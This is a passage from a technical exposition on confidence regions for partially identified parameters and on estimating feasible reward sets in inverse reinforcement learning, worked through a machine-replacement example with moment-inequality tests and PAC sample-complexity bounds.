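Φ(C + w/s) − Φ(−C),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The upper end gives the same expression by symmetry, and values in between do better. When w/s is large, the first term is practically 1 and C = 1.645 gives 0.95. When w is zero, C = 1.645 gives only 0.90.

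An analyst who used 1.96 when everyone answered and 1.645 as soon as one answer was missing would get a shorter confidence interval by losing data. Imbens and Manski remove the jump by solving for the C that makes the expression equal to 0.95. The solution is 1.96 when w is zero, 1.77 when w is half a standard error, 1.68 at one standard error and 1.65 at two.

Short intervals also occur in the machine example. The width of the interval is U − L = ln((1 − q)/q) + 0.9 ln(q/p), which is the reward for keeping a worn machine minus the reward for replacing it. This difference shrinks as the owner replaces worn machines more often, and it reaches zero at q = 0.876. Above that q, no reward satisfies the sign assumptions. The table shows four owners who differ only in q. The last two columns give the normal approximation to the probability that the region built with 1.645 contains the lower end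 of the interval, which is the value it covers least often.

| Chance of replacing a worn machine | Identified interval | Coverage with 500 decisions per state | Coverage with 50,000 decisions per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.473 to 2.921 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 0.850 | 2.969 to 3.160 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| 0.870 | 3.125 to 3.171 | 0.919 | 0.950 |
| 0.875 | 3.167 to 3.173 | 0.903 | 0.924 |

For each of these owners, coverage goes to 0.95 as the log grows. This is pointwise validity, and it does not guarantee coverage near 0.95 for every owner at any given log length. With 50,000 decisions, coverage is no longer too low for the third owner, but it still is for the fourth. A longer log would fix the fourth owner's coverage too, but coverage would still be too low for an owner with q closer to 0.876. At every sample size some owner has coverage close to 0.90, and the analyst cannot rule out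 in advance that she is studying that owner.

Uniform validity rules this out. It requires

lim inf inf inf Pr(θ is in the region) ≥ 0.95,

where the inner infimum runs over all values θ in the identified set, the next over all data distributions that the analyst allows, and the limit is taken last, as the sample grows. One sample size must then be large enough for every owner. For uniform set coverage, the event inside the brackets is that the region contains the whole set.

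Always using a critical value of 1.96 is a simple way to get uniform point coverage. Coverage is at least 95% however wide the identified set is, and the region for the original owner is only about 5% longer.

The guarantee still holds only for the distributions that the analyst allows. Imbens and Manski require the variances of the estimated ends to stay below a finite limit. In the machine example, this excludes owners who almost never replace a new machine. An owner who replaces a new machine once in a thousand decisions would show no replacements in 500 decisions about 61% of the time, and the estimate of ln p would then be minus infinity. The analyst therefore needs a lower bound on p to claim uniform validity.

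### What Stoye corrected

The analyst usually has to estimate the width as well, and Imbens and Manski's equation for C uses that estimate. In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2009) found that their proof of uniform validity then relies on a hidden assumption. The estimated width must be superefficient when the true width is near zero, meaning its error there must shrink faster than the usual 1/√n.

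The survey example satisfies this assumption. If everyone in the population answers, the share of missing answers in any sample is exactly zero, so the analyst learns the width without error. Stoye points out in a 2007 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, that the assumption fails in other important applications, notably when the two ends come from separate inequalities.

It fails for the machine too. When q is 0.876 and the true width is zero, the estimated width with 500 decisions per state still has a standard error of 0.17, and in about half of all logs the estimated upper end would fall below the lower one. If the estimated width were two standard errors too high, it would be 0.34, and the equation would return a critical value of 1.65 instead of 1.96, the correct value for an interval of no width. The equation adds a further distortion by using the larger of the two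 standard errors for both ends. Stoye shows that the interval is valid under a weaker form of superefficiency than Imbens and Manski assumed, but expects it to be invalid without any superefficiency.

His replacement sets the estimated width to zero whenever it falls below a threshold. The threshold shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error, so the procedure eventually treats a true width of zero as zero. The analyst uses this adjusted width only to choose the critical values, and still builds the interval from the original estimates. There are now two critical values, one for each end, and she picks the pair that makes the interval shortest while keeping the coverage of each end at 95%, given the estimated correlation between the estimates of the two ends.

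The method is uniformly valid without superefficiency, but it gives longer intervals than necessary when the true width is small but not zero, and the analyst has to choose the threshold without much guidance. If the estimated upper end is far enough below the estimated lower end, the interval is empty, which Stoye interprets as evidence against the assumption that the bounds are in the right order.

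The original owner's region for each value remains [1.29, 3.27]. Her estimated width of 1.448 has a standard error of 0.130, so it is eleven standard errors from zero, and any sensible threshold leaves it unchanged.

### Regions for several rewards at once

A reward function has several entries, and an analyst may want a confidence region for all of them together. Let a be the reward for keeping a new machine and b the reward for keeping a worn one. The identified set for the pair (a, b) is the line segment from (1.473, 0) to (2.921, 1.448), which contains every pair with a − b = L, a ≤ U and b ≥ 0. Moving two endpoints outwards is no longer enough to build a confidence region.

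One solution is to measure how badly each pair violates the restrictions. A criterion function is zero on the identified set and positive everywhere else. In this example its sample version could be

Q(a,b) = [(a − b − L)/0.113]² + [max(a − U, 0)/0.210]²,

with the estimates in place of L and U, and only pairs with b ≥ 0 allowed. The first term penalises a pair for having the wrong difference and the second for having too large an a. Manski and Tamer brought this idea to partial identification in 2002. Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer (2006), in *Estimation and confidence regions for parameter sets in econometric models*, developed it into a general method for confidence regions, which Molinari reviews.

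The region consists of all pairs for which Q is at most some cutoff. For the region to cover the whole set, the cutoff must, in 95% of samples, exceed Q at every point of the true segment. Q is largest at the segment's upper end, and with a correlation of 0.84 between the two errors, the cutoff is about 5.70. The region is then a narrow strip around the estimated segment.

The values of a in this strip form the interval [1.20, 3.42], which is longer than the [1.25, 3.33] found earlier for the same reward because the strip also allows for errors in b. The difference grows with the number of parameters. Molinari gives the example of a regression with ten coefficients whose estimates are independent with equal variance. An interval built for one coefficient extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, but one read off a joint region for all ten extends 4.28. An analyst who only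 cares about one reward should build the interval for that reward directly.

Chernozhukov and colleagues guarantee coverage of the whole set, but only pointwise in the data distribution. Romano and Shaikh later proposed uniformly valid regions for sets. For point coverage, the cutoff can vary across candidate rewards, which amounts to testing each candidate separately.

The method works even if the identified set is not convex, for example when the discount factor is unknown and the set may consist of separate pieces. However, to show how quickly the estimated set approaches the true one, Chernozhukov and colleagues assume that the criterion rises at least as fast as some power of the distance from the identified set. Molinari gives an example where this condition fails. Two parameters cannot be negative and their product is zero, so at least one of them must be zero. If both equal some small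 d, they violate the equation by only d². Sampling error is about 1/√n, so the data cannot rule out a d of about n to the power −1/4. With 10,000 observations that is 0.1, whereas an ordinary estimate would be accurate to about 0.01. The restrictions on a and b are linear, so they do not cause this loss of precision.

If the set is convex and bounded, the analyst can instead describe it by its support function. For a direction u, the support function h(u) is the largest value of u·θ over points θ in the set, so it measures how far the set extends in that direction. Its values in all directions determine the set. For the segment above, h(1,0) is 2.921 and h(−1,0) is −1.473. The earlier intervals for a use the support function in only these two directions, which makes the approach convenient for single rewards.

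To cover the whole identified set, the analyst can use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in either of two sets to the nearest point in the other. For bounded convex sets, it equals the largest gap between their support functions over all unit vectors. If the estimated support function falls short of the true one by at most r in every direction, expanding the estimated set by r covers the true set. For 95% coverage, the analyst sets r to the 95th percentile of the largest shortfall.

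Beresteanu and Molinari introduced this approach to econometrics in 2008 for sets that are averages of random sets. In a regression where the data give only each person's income bracket, each person contributes a line segment of possible values. A linear transformation of the average of these segments gives the set of regression coefficients. Its support function is an ordinary average, so familiar results about averages apply. Kaido showed in 2016 that the approach also works for sets defined by a criterion function, provided that the criterion is convex both in the sample and in the population. The Q above is convex. Kaido also needed the growth condition above and a condition ensuring that the points where the sample criterion is zero estimate the set well. The analyst can then compute the support function by convex optimisation.

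Beresteanu and Molinari's regions have exactly the stated coverage in large samples when the set is strictly convex, meaning its boundary has no flat parts, but the segment is flat. In the direction (1, −1), every point of the segment gives the same value, 1.473. A slight change of direction makes one end or the other the unique maximizer, so the support function has a kink at (1, −1). Fang and Santos proved that the standard bootstrap, which approximates sampling error by resampling the data, fails at such kinks, and they proposed a modified version. Chandrasekhar and colleagues add a little noise to the data to remove the kinks, which makes the regions slightly too large.

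Identified sets of rewards usually have flat boundaries, because exact optimality and the softmax model both impose linear constraints when the transitions and discount factor are known. Without restrictions on the rewards, these sets are unbounded. If the analyst estimates the transition probabilities, the estimated plane of softmax rewards tilts relative to the true one, and two planes that are not parallel are infinitely far apart in Hausdorff distance. In that case, a confidence region based on that distance is meaningful only if the rewards are bounded.

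## How does testing one candidate reward at a time yield a confidence region?

An analyst can avoid computing distances between sets by testing one candidate reward at a time. The confidence region consists of the candidates the test does not reject, a construction econometricians call test inversion. If the test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting any given reward that fits the owner's behaviour, each such reward has at least a 95% chance of being in the region. This property is called point coverage, and it holds whatever the shape of the identified set, even if the set is unbounded.

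### The feasible set as a list of inequalities

Take an owner who is exactly optimal, always keeps a new machine and always replaces a worn one. Her discount factor is 0.9, and a new machine that she keeps becomes worn with probability w. The analyst knows that keeping a new machine has reward 1 and that replacing either machine has reward −1. She wants to learn c, the reward for keeping a worn machine. The values of the owner's policy satisfy

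V(new) = 1 + 0.9 [(1 − w) V(new) + w V(worn)] and V(worn) = −1 + 0.9 V(new).

They do not involve c, because the owner never keeps a worn machine. With w = 0.5, V(new) is 3.793 and V(worn) is 2.414.

If the owner keeps a worn machine for one period and then returns to her usual policy, she gets c + 0.9 V(worn). Her usual policy is worth at least as much if c ≤ 0.1 V(worn) = 0.241. If she instead replaces a new machine once and also then returns to her usual policy, she gets −1 + 0.9 V(new), which is 1.379 less than V(new), so her usual policy is worth more in that state. Each state and unchosen action gives one such inequality, and together these advantage conditions define the feasible reward set.

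Considering longer deviations does not change the set. An owner who kept worn machines forever would get 10c from a worn machine, and 10c ≤ 2.414 gives the same bound as the one-step deviation. In general, a permanent change of action in one state changes the value there by the one-step advantage times the expected discounted number of visits to that state, so the one-step and permanent comparisons always have the same sign.

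For any w, the bound is c ≤ (0.8 − 0.9w)/(1 + 0.9w). Let Z be 1 if a new machine wears out when the owner keeps it and 0 if it does not, so that the average of Z is w. Multiplying out gives

E[0.8 − c − 0.9(1 + c)Z] ≥ 0.

This is a moment inequality, a restriction that an average is nonnegative when computed at the true parameter. Econometricians have many tests for such restrictions.

### The same inequalities in games between firms

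Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, use inequalities of this kind to estimate the profits of competing firms. Each firm decides, for example, whether to enter a market, leave it or invest, knowing the state of the market and a private shock to its own profit. In equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its strategy while its rivals keep theirs. For every firm i, state s and alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

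Vᵢ(s; σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ; θ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ; θ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the rivals' strategies and θ for the unknown parameters of the profit functions. The identified set contains every θ that satisfies all these inequalities. With one firm and no shocks, it is the feasible reward set, restricted to the form that the analyst has chosen for profits.

In this method, the analyst first estimates the firms' strategies and the transition probabilities from the data. She then looks for values of θ that make the estimated strategies better than the alternatives, without computing an equilibrium. If profits are linear in θ and the distribution of the shocks is known, the values of the strategies are also linear in θ, so she has to simulate each strategy only once. The machine's values are likewise linear in the rewards, since each is a sum of rewards weighted by how often, in discounted terms, the owner collects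 them.

For each θ, Bajari and colleagues average the squared violations over a chosen list of alternative strategies. The list can consist of strategies that differ from the estimated one in a single state, which are the permanent deviations described above. A list that leaves out informative alternatives gives an outer set.

Bajari and colleagues tried the method on simulated data about a machine with five ages. Maintenance costs 1 per year of age, replacement costs 4 at any age, and the shocks are normal with a known variance. They treat both costs as identified in this example, so their estimates are single numbers. Over 500 simulated data sets with 400 observations each, the estimated replacement cost averaged 4.02, with a standard deviation of 0.53. With 50 observations each, it averaged 3.57, with a standard deviation of 2.35. When the assumptions leave a set of possible parameters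 instead of a single value, they use the same inequalities to build a confidence region by test inversion.

### Testing a reward of 0.25

Suppose the owner has kept a new machine 500 times, and it wore out in 250 of those cases. The estimate of w is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.0224. The slope of the bound on c with respect to w is −1.62/(1 + 0.9w)² = −0.77, so the bound has a standard error of 0.017.

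A reward of c = 0.25 lies outside the plug-in set, which the analyst gets by putting the estimate of w into the formula, but it exceeds the estimated bound of 0.241 by only half a standard error. It would fit the owner's behaviour if the true w were 0.489, which is quite compatible with 250 failures in 500 periods. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects only candidates more than 1.645 standard errors above the bound, so the confidence region is c ≤ 0.270. A reward of 0.30 lies outside the region because it would require a w of 0.427, more than three standard errors below the estimate.

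Point coverage and set coverage coincide here because the identified set is everything up to the true bound, so the region contains the whole set whenever it contains the bound.

The owner never keeps a worn machine, so her log has no data on what would happen if she did. The analyst has to know from another source that a worn machine stays worn.

### Which inequalities matter?

The test above ignored the inequality for replacing a new machine. To include it, the analyst can divide each violation by its standard error and use the larger ratio as her test statistic. For c = 0.25, the first ratio is 0.5 and the second is −1.379/0.019, or about −72, because the second inequality is far from binding. The statistic is therefore 0.5 with or without the second inequality, but the critical value depends on how many inequalities could plausibly produce a large violation by chance.

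An inequality that binds, meaning it holds with equality, appears violated in about half of all samples, while one that is clearly slack almost never does. The distribution of the test statistic therefore changes abruptly with the list of binding inequalities. The analyst does not know that list, and it differs from one candidate reward to the next. Kline, Pakes and Tamer (2021), in *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization*, describe this as a central difficulty of the field.

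The most cautious solution is to act as if every inequality binds, which is the least favourable case and gives the largest critical value. If the analyst allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for each of the two inequalities, the critical value is 1.96 and the region becomes c ≤ 0.275. As Kline and colleagues note, an advantage is that she can use the same critical value for every candidate. However, irrelevant inequalities make the region larger.

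The analyst can estimate the critical value from the data by subsampling. Bajari and colleagues recommend a version by Romano and Shaikh, which Kline and colleagues report to be uniformly valid. For each candidate, the analyst draws many subsamples much smaller than the log, computes the squared violations in each and multiplies them by the subsample size. The 95th percentile of the results is the critical value. She keeps the candidate if the squared violations in the full log, multiplied by the log's size, are no larger than the critical value. In the machine example, she has to re-estimate w in every subsample because all the sampling error comes from w.

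For c = 0.25, the statistic from the full log is 500 × 0.0086² = 0.037, and subsamples of 50 periods give a critical value of roughly 0.4. The slack inequality is still about 23 standard errors from binding in a subsample, so it doesn't affect the critical value. An inequality that was slack by three standard errors in the full log would be slack by only one in the subsamples. It would then raise the critical value too much and make the region too large. The analyst also has to choose the subsample size.

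Generalised moment selection, which Andrews and Soares proposed in 2010, removes the clearly slack inequalities before computing the critical value. The slack of each inequality matters in units of its standard error, and in those units the estimate is off by about one however large the sample is. Andrews and Soares therefore divide the estimated slack, in those units, by a number that grows slowly with the sample size n. *Confidence Intervals for Projections of Partially Identified Parameters* (Kaido, Molinari and Stoye, 2016) recommends √(ln n) and describes a common version of the rule, in which the analyst drops an inequality if its scaled slack exceeds one and otherwise treats it as binding.

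With 500 observations, √(ln n) is 2.49, so she drops any inequality that is slack by more than 2.49 standard errors. This removes the inequality for replacing a new machine, so the critical value returns to 1.645 and the region is again c ≤ 0.270. An inequality that binds would look that slack in about 0.6% of samples, and this share falls to zero as the number of observations grows. An inequality that is slack by two standard errors is still treated as binding, which again errs on the side of a larger region.

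### One reward when others are unknown

So far c has been the only unknown. Suppose the analyst must also estimate the replacement cost, k, and her invoices average 1 with a standard error of 0.05. At w = 0.5 the bound is c ≤ (0.9 − 0.55k)/1.45, so a cheaper replacement allows a higher c. She still wants only an upper limit for c.

She could use projection, which means building a region for the pair (k, c) and then reporting the largest c in it. The region contains the pairs for which k is within C standard errors of 1 and c exceeds its bound by at most C standard errors. C has to be 2.12 for the region to contain a true pair on the boundary with probability 0.95. The largest c in the region is about 0.32, which occurs at the lowest allowed k and the largest allowed violation of the bound.

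The projected limit of 0.32 is too cautious for a statement about c alone. The errors in w and k contribute 0.017 and 0.019 to the standard error of the bound. Because these errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.017² + 0.019²) = 0.026, and an upper limit of 0.241 + 1.645 × 0.026, or about 0.28, is enough for 95% coverage. The projected limit is three standard errors above the estimated bound and would cover a c at the true bound about 99.9% of the time.

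Kaido and colleagues correct this with calibrated projection, which still projects a joint region but lowers C until the projection covers the parameter of interest, rather than the whole vector, with probability 0.95. At each candidate vector, they approximate the inequalities as linear and simulate the sampling errors with a bootstrap. In each bootstrap draw, they use linear programming to check whether shifting the other parameters, with the parameter of interest held fixed, can satisfy all the inequalities relaxed by C. The critical value is the smallest C for which such a shift exists in 95% of the draws. In the example, C falls from 2.12 to about 1.16, and the upper limit for c falls to 0.28. The same method works for smooth functions of the parameters, including some counterfactual predictions.

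Bugni, Canay and Shi (2017) use a different method, called profiling. For each value of c, the analyst finds the k that minimises the largest standardised violation, then compares this minimum with a critical value for the minimum itself. In the example, the minimum is (c − 0.241)/0.036 and the critical value is again 1.16, so the limit is the same. Kaido and colleagues show that the two methods agree in large samples when the problem is well behaved.

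In less regular problems, each method has been proved valid in some cases where the other has not, and sets of rewards raise difficulties for both. If a flat boundary of such a set is almost, but not exactly, at right angles to the direction of interest, a tiny error in the boundary's estimated slope can greatly change the critical value. Kaido and colleagues solve this problem by limiting how far the other parameters may shift, which makes the interval slightly larger. They say that Bugni, Canay and Shi's assumptions exclude such cases.

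Calibrated projection requires that the errors in the nearly binding inequalities not be too closely related, with an exception for inequalities that cannot cross. This requirement can fail in IRL because many inequalities may depend on the same few estimated transition probabilities. Both of the machine's inequalities depend on w, for example, but this does no harm because only one of them is close to binding.

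### One inequality per state and unchosen action

A problem with 100 states and four actions has 300 one-step inequalities if the expert takes one action in each state. Comparing the expert's policy with every other deterministic policy would give about 10⁶⁰. Both lists define the same set, so the shorter one is enough when the probabilities are known. When the probabilities are estimated, a redundant inequality can still be useful if it is estimated precisely, as Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2013) point out in *Inference on Causal and Structural Parameters Using Many Moment Inequalities*. They mention Ryan's study of the cement industry, which used Bajari and colleagues' approach with 1,250 alternative policies and only 517 observations.

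Their test uses the largest standardised violation, as above. For p inequalities, n observations and a 5% level, the simplest critical value is

z/√(1 − z²/n), where z is the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/p).

The value of z is 1.645 for one inequality, 1.96 for two, 3.59 for 300 and 4.65 for 30,000. It grows slowly because normal tails are thin. Going from 300 to 30,000 inequalities raises the critical value by less than a third, so the analyst loses little by including them all. A statistic that adds up the squared violations would be better at detecting many small violations, but Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato expect its critical value to grow much faster with p.

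The formula needs no simulation and is the same for every candidate reward, but its guarantee requires a lot of data. One condition of the theorem is that n is at least (Mz)⁶, where M measures how heavy the tails of the standardised observations are. For a fair coin M is 1, so 300 inequalities require about 2,100 observations. If one of the inequalities depends on an event with probability 0.01, M³ is 9.85 and the minimum rises to about 207,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test may work with less data. Even when the condition holds, the error rate only approaches 5% as n grows.

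Two refinements reduce the critical value. In the first, the analyst drops slack inequalities and sets aside part of the 5% significance level for the risk of dropping the wrong ones. If she sets aside one percentage point in the machine example, she drops inequalities that are slack by more than 5.7 standard errors. She then tests the one remaining inequality at the 4% level, which gives c ≤ 0.272.

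The second refinement simulates the largest violation with a bootstrap, which accounts for the correlation between inequalities. Both of the machine's inequalities move with the estimate of w, so the bootstrap gives the critical value for a single inequality, 1.645, without dropping either. This could help a lot in Markov decision problems, where a single estimated transition probability can affect the values of many states.

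These tests assume that each inequality is about an average of independent observations, but estimated values are more complicated functions of the data. For games observed in many separate markets, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato suggest a jackknife, in which the analyst recomputes the values with one market left out at a time and uses the changes to construct one approximate observation per market. With recorded demonstrations, separate trajectories could take the place of markets. For a single long log, the analyst would need their methods for dependent data.

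The table compares the work involved when there are J inequalities, one for each state and unchosen action.

| Method | Computation | Effect on the region |
|---|---|---|
| Least favourable value by formula | J comparisons per candidate reward | Grows slowly with J, even if most inequalities are slack |
| Moment selection | J comparisons and usually a simulation per candidate | Depends mainly on the inequalities close to binding |
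| Subsampling | New values in every subsample, then J comparisons per subsample and candidate | Depends on the subsample size |
| Projection | A search over whole reward functions | Often much too large for a single reward |
| Calibrated projection | Many linear programs with J or more constraints at each reward function that the search visits | Close to the stated coverage in regular problems |
| Profiling | A nonlinear minimisation in every bootstrap draw | Similar to calibrated projection in regular problems |

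In one simulation, Kaido and colleagues made profiling about four times faster with a better search algorithm, and calibrated projection was about 17 times faster than this improved profiling. Their algorithm computes the critical value at a limited number of points and uses a statistical model to predict it elsewhere.

Testing one fully specified reward function therefore takes little computation even in a large problem, but describing the whole region is hard. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function has 400 entries, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10⁴⁰⁰ points. An analyst who wants a bounded region also has to fix the scale and restrict the form of the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few known features.

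Because the inequalities are linear in the reward, linear programming can find the extremes of the estimated set. But if the analyst estimates the transition probabilities, the standard error of each inequality also depends on the candidate reward, so the confidence region has curved sides and need not be convex, even though the set it covers is convex.

Several methods use linear structure to make inference on single parameters easier to compute. One that Kline and colleagues list, by Andrews, Roth and Pakes, suits problems in which the unwanted parameters enter linearly with coefficients that the analyst can treat as given. The softmax model with known transitions has this form because the estimated choice probabilities affect only the constants. Under exact optimality with estimated transitions, the coefficients contain sampling error, so the problem does not have this form.

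A test by Cox and Shi requires neither simulation nor a choice of threshold. It measures how far the estimated averages are from satisfying the inequalities, accounting for correlations among the averages, and compares the squared distance with a chi-squared critical value. The degrees of freedom are the number of inequalities that bind at the nearest point satisfying all of them, not counting redundant ones. For c = 0.25 in the original example, that number is one, so the analyst compares 0.5² = 0.25 with 3.84 and does not reject. With hundreds of inequalities, the test requires solving a quadratic program for each candidate and reliably estimating the covariance matrix, which is hard when there are more inequalities than observations.

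## How does inverse reinforcement learning theory estimate the whole feasible set?

IRL theorists estimate the feasible set itself and ask how many observations bring the estimate close to the true set, whereas an econometrician who inverts a test decides about one candidate reward at a time and never needs to estimate the set. IRL theorists came to this question late. The linear constraints that Ng and Russell published in 2000 already describe every reward that fits, but most later algorithms used such constraints to select a single reward. According to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), some researchers select it with a heuristic, as Ng and Russell did, and others add information until only one reward remains.

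Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the whole set of compatible rewards and how errors in the estimated policy and environment affect it. The analyst can then wait to choose a single reward until she knows what she needs it for. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended their analysis to problems with a fixed number of periods. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what it means to estimate the whole set accurately and worked out how much data this takes.

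### A formula for every feasible reward

Suppose the problem lasts H periods without discounting, and both rewards and transition probabilities may differ between periods. V_h(s) is the expert's expected total reward from period h onwards, and V is zero after the last period. As before, the actions an optimal expert takes have an advantage of zero, and the others cannot have a positive one. Let A_h(s,a) ≥ 0 be the shortfall, which is the advantage with its sign reversed. Then r_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)|s,a] equals V_h(s) − A_h(s,a), and solving for the reward gives

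r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)|s,a] − A_h(s,a) · 1{the expert never takes a in s},

where the last factor is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Conversely, any function V and any non-negative A produce a reward that fits. Working backwards from the last period shows that V is then the expert's value function, and no action does better than hers. The formula therefore gives the whole feasible set. (*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* prints a plus sign before the expected future value, but the derivation requires a minus.)

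The first two terms are the potential shaping described earlier. They set the current reward to the difference between the current value and the expected value next period. The third term makes untaken actions worse by any amount the analyst chooses. Under the softmax model, this term was the log of the choice probability, which the data determined. Here the data determine only whether the term is zero or may be negative.

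### What counts as a good estimate?

Metelli and colleagues let the analyst query a generative model. For any state, action and period she picks, the model returns one random next state and shows what the expert would do in the chosen state and period. This gives her more information than a log of recorded demonstrations. She estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency and uses these estimates to compute R̂, an estimate of the true feasible set R.

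To compare the sets, they restrict rewards to values between −1 and 1 and measure the distance d between two reward functions by the largest difference in any entry. The Hausdorff distance dist(R, R̂) is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the direction from the true set to the estimate to recall, and the reverse direction to precision. An estimate consisting of all rewards between −1 and 1 would have perfect recall because it includes every feasible reward, and an estimate containing only the zero reward would have perfect precision because the zero reward is always feasible. Neither estimate would be close to the true set in both directions.

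An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if

Pr(dist(R, R̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every set of transition probabilities and every expert policy that the theory allows. The number of queries it makes before stopping is its sample complexity.

Bounding the error in every entry of a reward function also bounds the error in later uses of it. If two reward functions differ by at most ε in every entry, their optimal values differ by at most Hε, because at most H rewards remain to be collected. A policy that is optimal under one loses at most 2Hε under the other, because the error can overstate that policy's value by up to Hε and understate the best policy's value by up to Hε.

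### Why close transition probabilities give close sets

In a two-period version of the machine example, the owner keeps a new machine and replaces a worn one. A new machine that she keeps wears out with probability 0.5. Suppose V is 1 for a new machine in either period, 0 for a worn machine in the first period and −1 for a worn machine in the second. With suitable shortfalls A, the formula gives the rewards in the second column of the table.

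| Reward | True wear rate of 0.5 | Same V and A, wear rate of 0.6 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new machine, period 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Replace a new machine, period 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a new machine, period 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.833 |
| Each of the other five | −1 | −1 | −0.833 |

Suppose the analyst estimates the wear rate as 0.6. The original reward is not in her estimated set, because with that rate replacing a new machine in period 1 would be worth 1 and keeping it only 0.8. To find a nearby reward in the set, she keeps V and A fixed and puts the estimated wear rate into the formula. Only the reward for keeping a new machine in period 1 changes, from 1 to 1.2.

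The new reward makes the owner optimal but exceeds the allowed maximum of 1. Earlier analyses stopped here, and Metelli and colleagues point out that the reward constructed this way may therefore lie outside the estimated set. They fix this by dividing all rewards by 1.2, which keeps the same policies optimal and brings every entry back between −1 and 1. The largest difference from the original reward is 0.167.

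The general proof follows the same steps. Let η be the largest change in any reward when the estimated probabilities replace the true ones, and let r̃ be the changed reward. No entry of r̃ exceeds 1 + η in size, so r̃/(1 + η) is an allowed reward. Its distance from r in any entry is at most

(|r − r̃| + η|r|)/(1 + η) ≤ 2η/(1 + η).

With η = 0.2, this bound is 0.333, twice the actual difference. The construction may not find the nearest reward. In the example, a reward at a distance of 0.091 also fits the estimated wear rate.

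What remains is to bound η. When the analyst knows the expert's policy, the change in a reward is the difference between two averages of V_{h+1}, one with the true probabilities p and one with the estimates p̂. Because V_{h+1} cannot exceed the number of remaining periods in size, the change is at most that number times ‖p − p̂‖₁, the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. Metelli and colleagues obtain

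dist(R, R̂) ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ), with ρ = max (H − h + 1) ‖p_h(·|s,a) − p̂_h(·|s,a)‖₁,

where the maximum is over all states, actions and periods. The argument works equally well starting from a reward in the estimated set, so the bound covers both directions of the Hausdorff distance. In the example ρ is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the bound is 0.571.

Because the rewards are bounded, the two sets can't be infinitely far apart, as the softmax planes could be. The proof also requires that each entry can be changed separately. Metelli and colleagues give examples in which further restrictions, such as equal rewards in all periods, keep the sets apart however close the probabilities are.

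If the analyst also has to learn the expert's policy, misestimating how often the expert takes an action does no harm, but missing an action entirely replaces an equality with an inequality, which can make the estimated set much too large. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time in some state, the analyst needs to observe the expert in that state 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing that action. No finite number of observations is enough for all experts unless the analyst assumes a minimum probability for every action the expert takes. The results below assume that the policy is known.

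### How many observations any method needs

Metelli and colleagues prove that every PAC algorithm faces some problem in which its expected number of queries is at least of order

H³SA (log(1/δ) + S)/ε²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The two terms in the brackets come from two families of difficult problems.

In the first family, the analyst has to find one action that behaves slightly differently from the rest. Suppose the owner sends her machine to a service firm, which returns it either sound or faulty, and it stays that way for the remaining m periods. She always uses the same firm, which returns a sound machine half the time. The other firms do the same, except that one of them may return a faulty machine with probability 0.5 + κ.

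A sound machine earns 1 per period and a faulty one −1, so using the worse rival would reduce her earnings by 2κm on average. Her choice of her usual firm could then be optimal even if that firm's immediate reward were 1 − 2κm and the rival's were 1. If the rival is no worse than the others, this reward is not feasible. The nearest feasible reward raises the first number and lowers the second until they are equal, changing each by κm. The feasible sets for the two cases are therefore at least κm apart. Once κm exceeds 2ε, no estimate can be within ε of both, so the analyst has to find out which case she is in.

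With 100 periods remaining and ε = 0.1, the analyst has to distinguish a failure rate of 50% from one of 50.2%. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits how reliably any test can tell two similar distributions apart, she needs at least log(1/(4δ))/(8κ²) observations on average. For δ = 0.01, that is about 100,000 observations for a single rival. Since κ is proportional to ε/m, the number grows with H²/ε². The difference could be in any state, action or period, so she has to repeat the test about SAH times, for a total on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε².

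The second family produces the extra factor S. The machine now comes back in one of N permanent conditions, where N is about half the number of states. The usual firm makes all N conditions equally likely. Each rival gives half of them a slightly higher probability, (1 + κ)/N, and the other half a slightly lower one, (1 − κ)/N. The analyst does not know which conditions each rival makes more likely.

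Metelli and colleagues select at least 2^(N/5) of the exponentially many possible patterns, such that any two differ in a fixed share of the conditions. For each pattern, the feasible set contains a reward that equals −1 in exactly the conditions the rival pattern makes more likely and 1 in the others. A wrong pattern therefore gives a set that is too far from the truth, by a distance again proportional to κ times the number of remaining periods. By Fano's inequality, picking the right pattern out of 2^(N/5) takes information proportional to N, and each observation provides at most about 2κ² of information. The analyst therefore needs on the order of S/κ² observations for each state, action and period, or H³S²A/ε² in total.

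A method must handle both families, so the two requirements combine into the bound above. If the transition probabilities are the same in every period, the method can pool observations from different periods, and H³ becomes H². The theorem's statement requires at least 12 periods and 9 states, but the proof of the part with the extra factor S assumes at least 131 periods and 16 states.

Demanding more certainty is cheap by comparison with adding states. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds only 4.6 to log(1/δ).

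### Sampling everything equally often

The algorithm that achieves this rate is very simple. In each round the analyst queries every combination of state, action and period once and updates the frequencies. After n rounds she computes

C_h(n) = 2√2 (H − h + 1) √(b(n)/n), where b(n) = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

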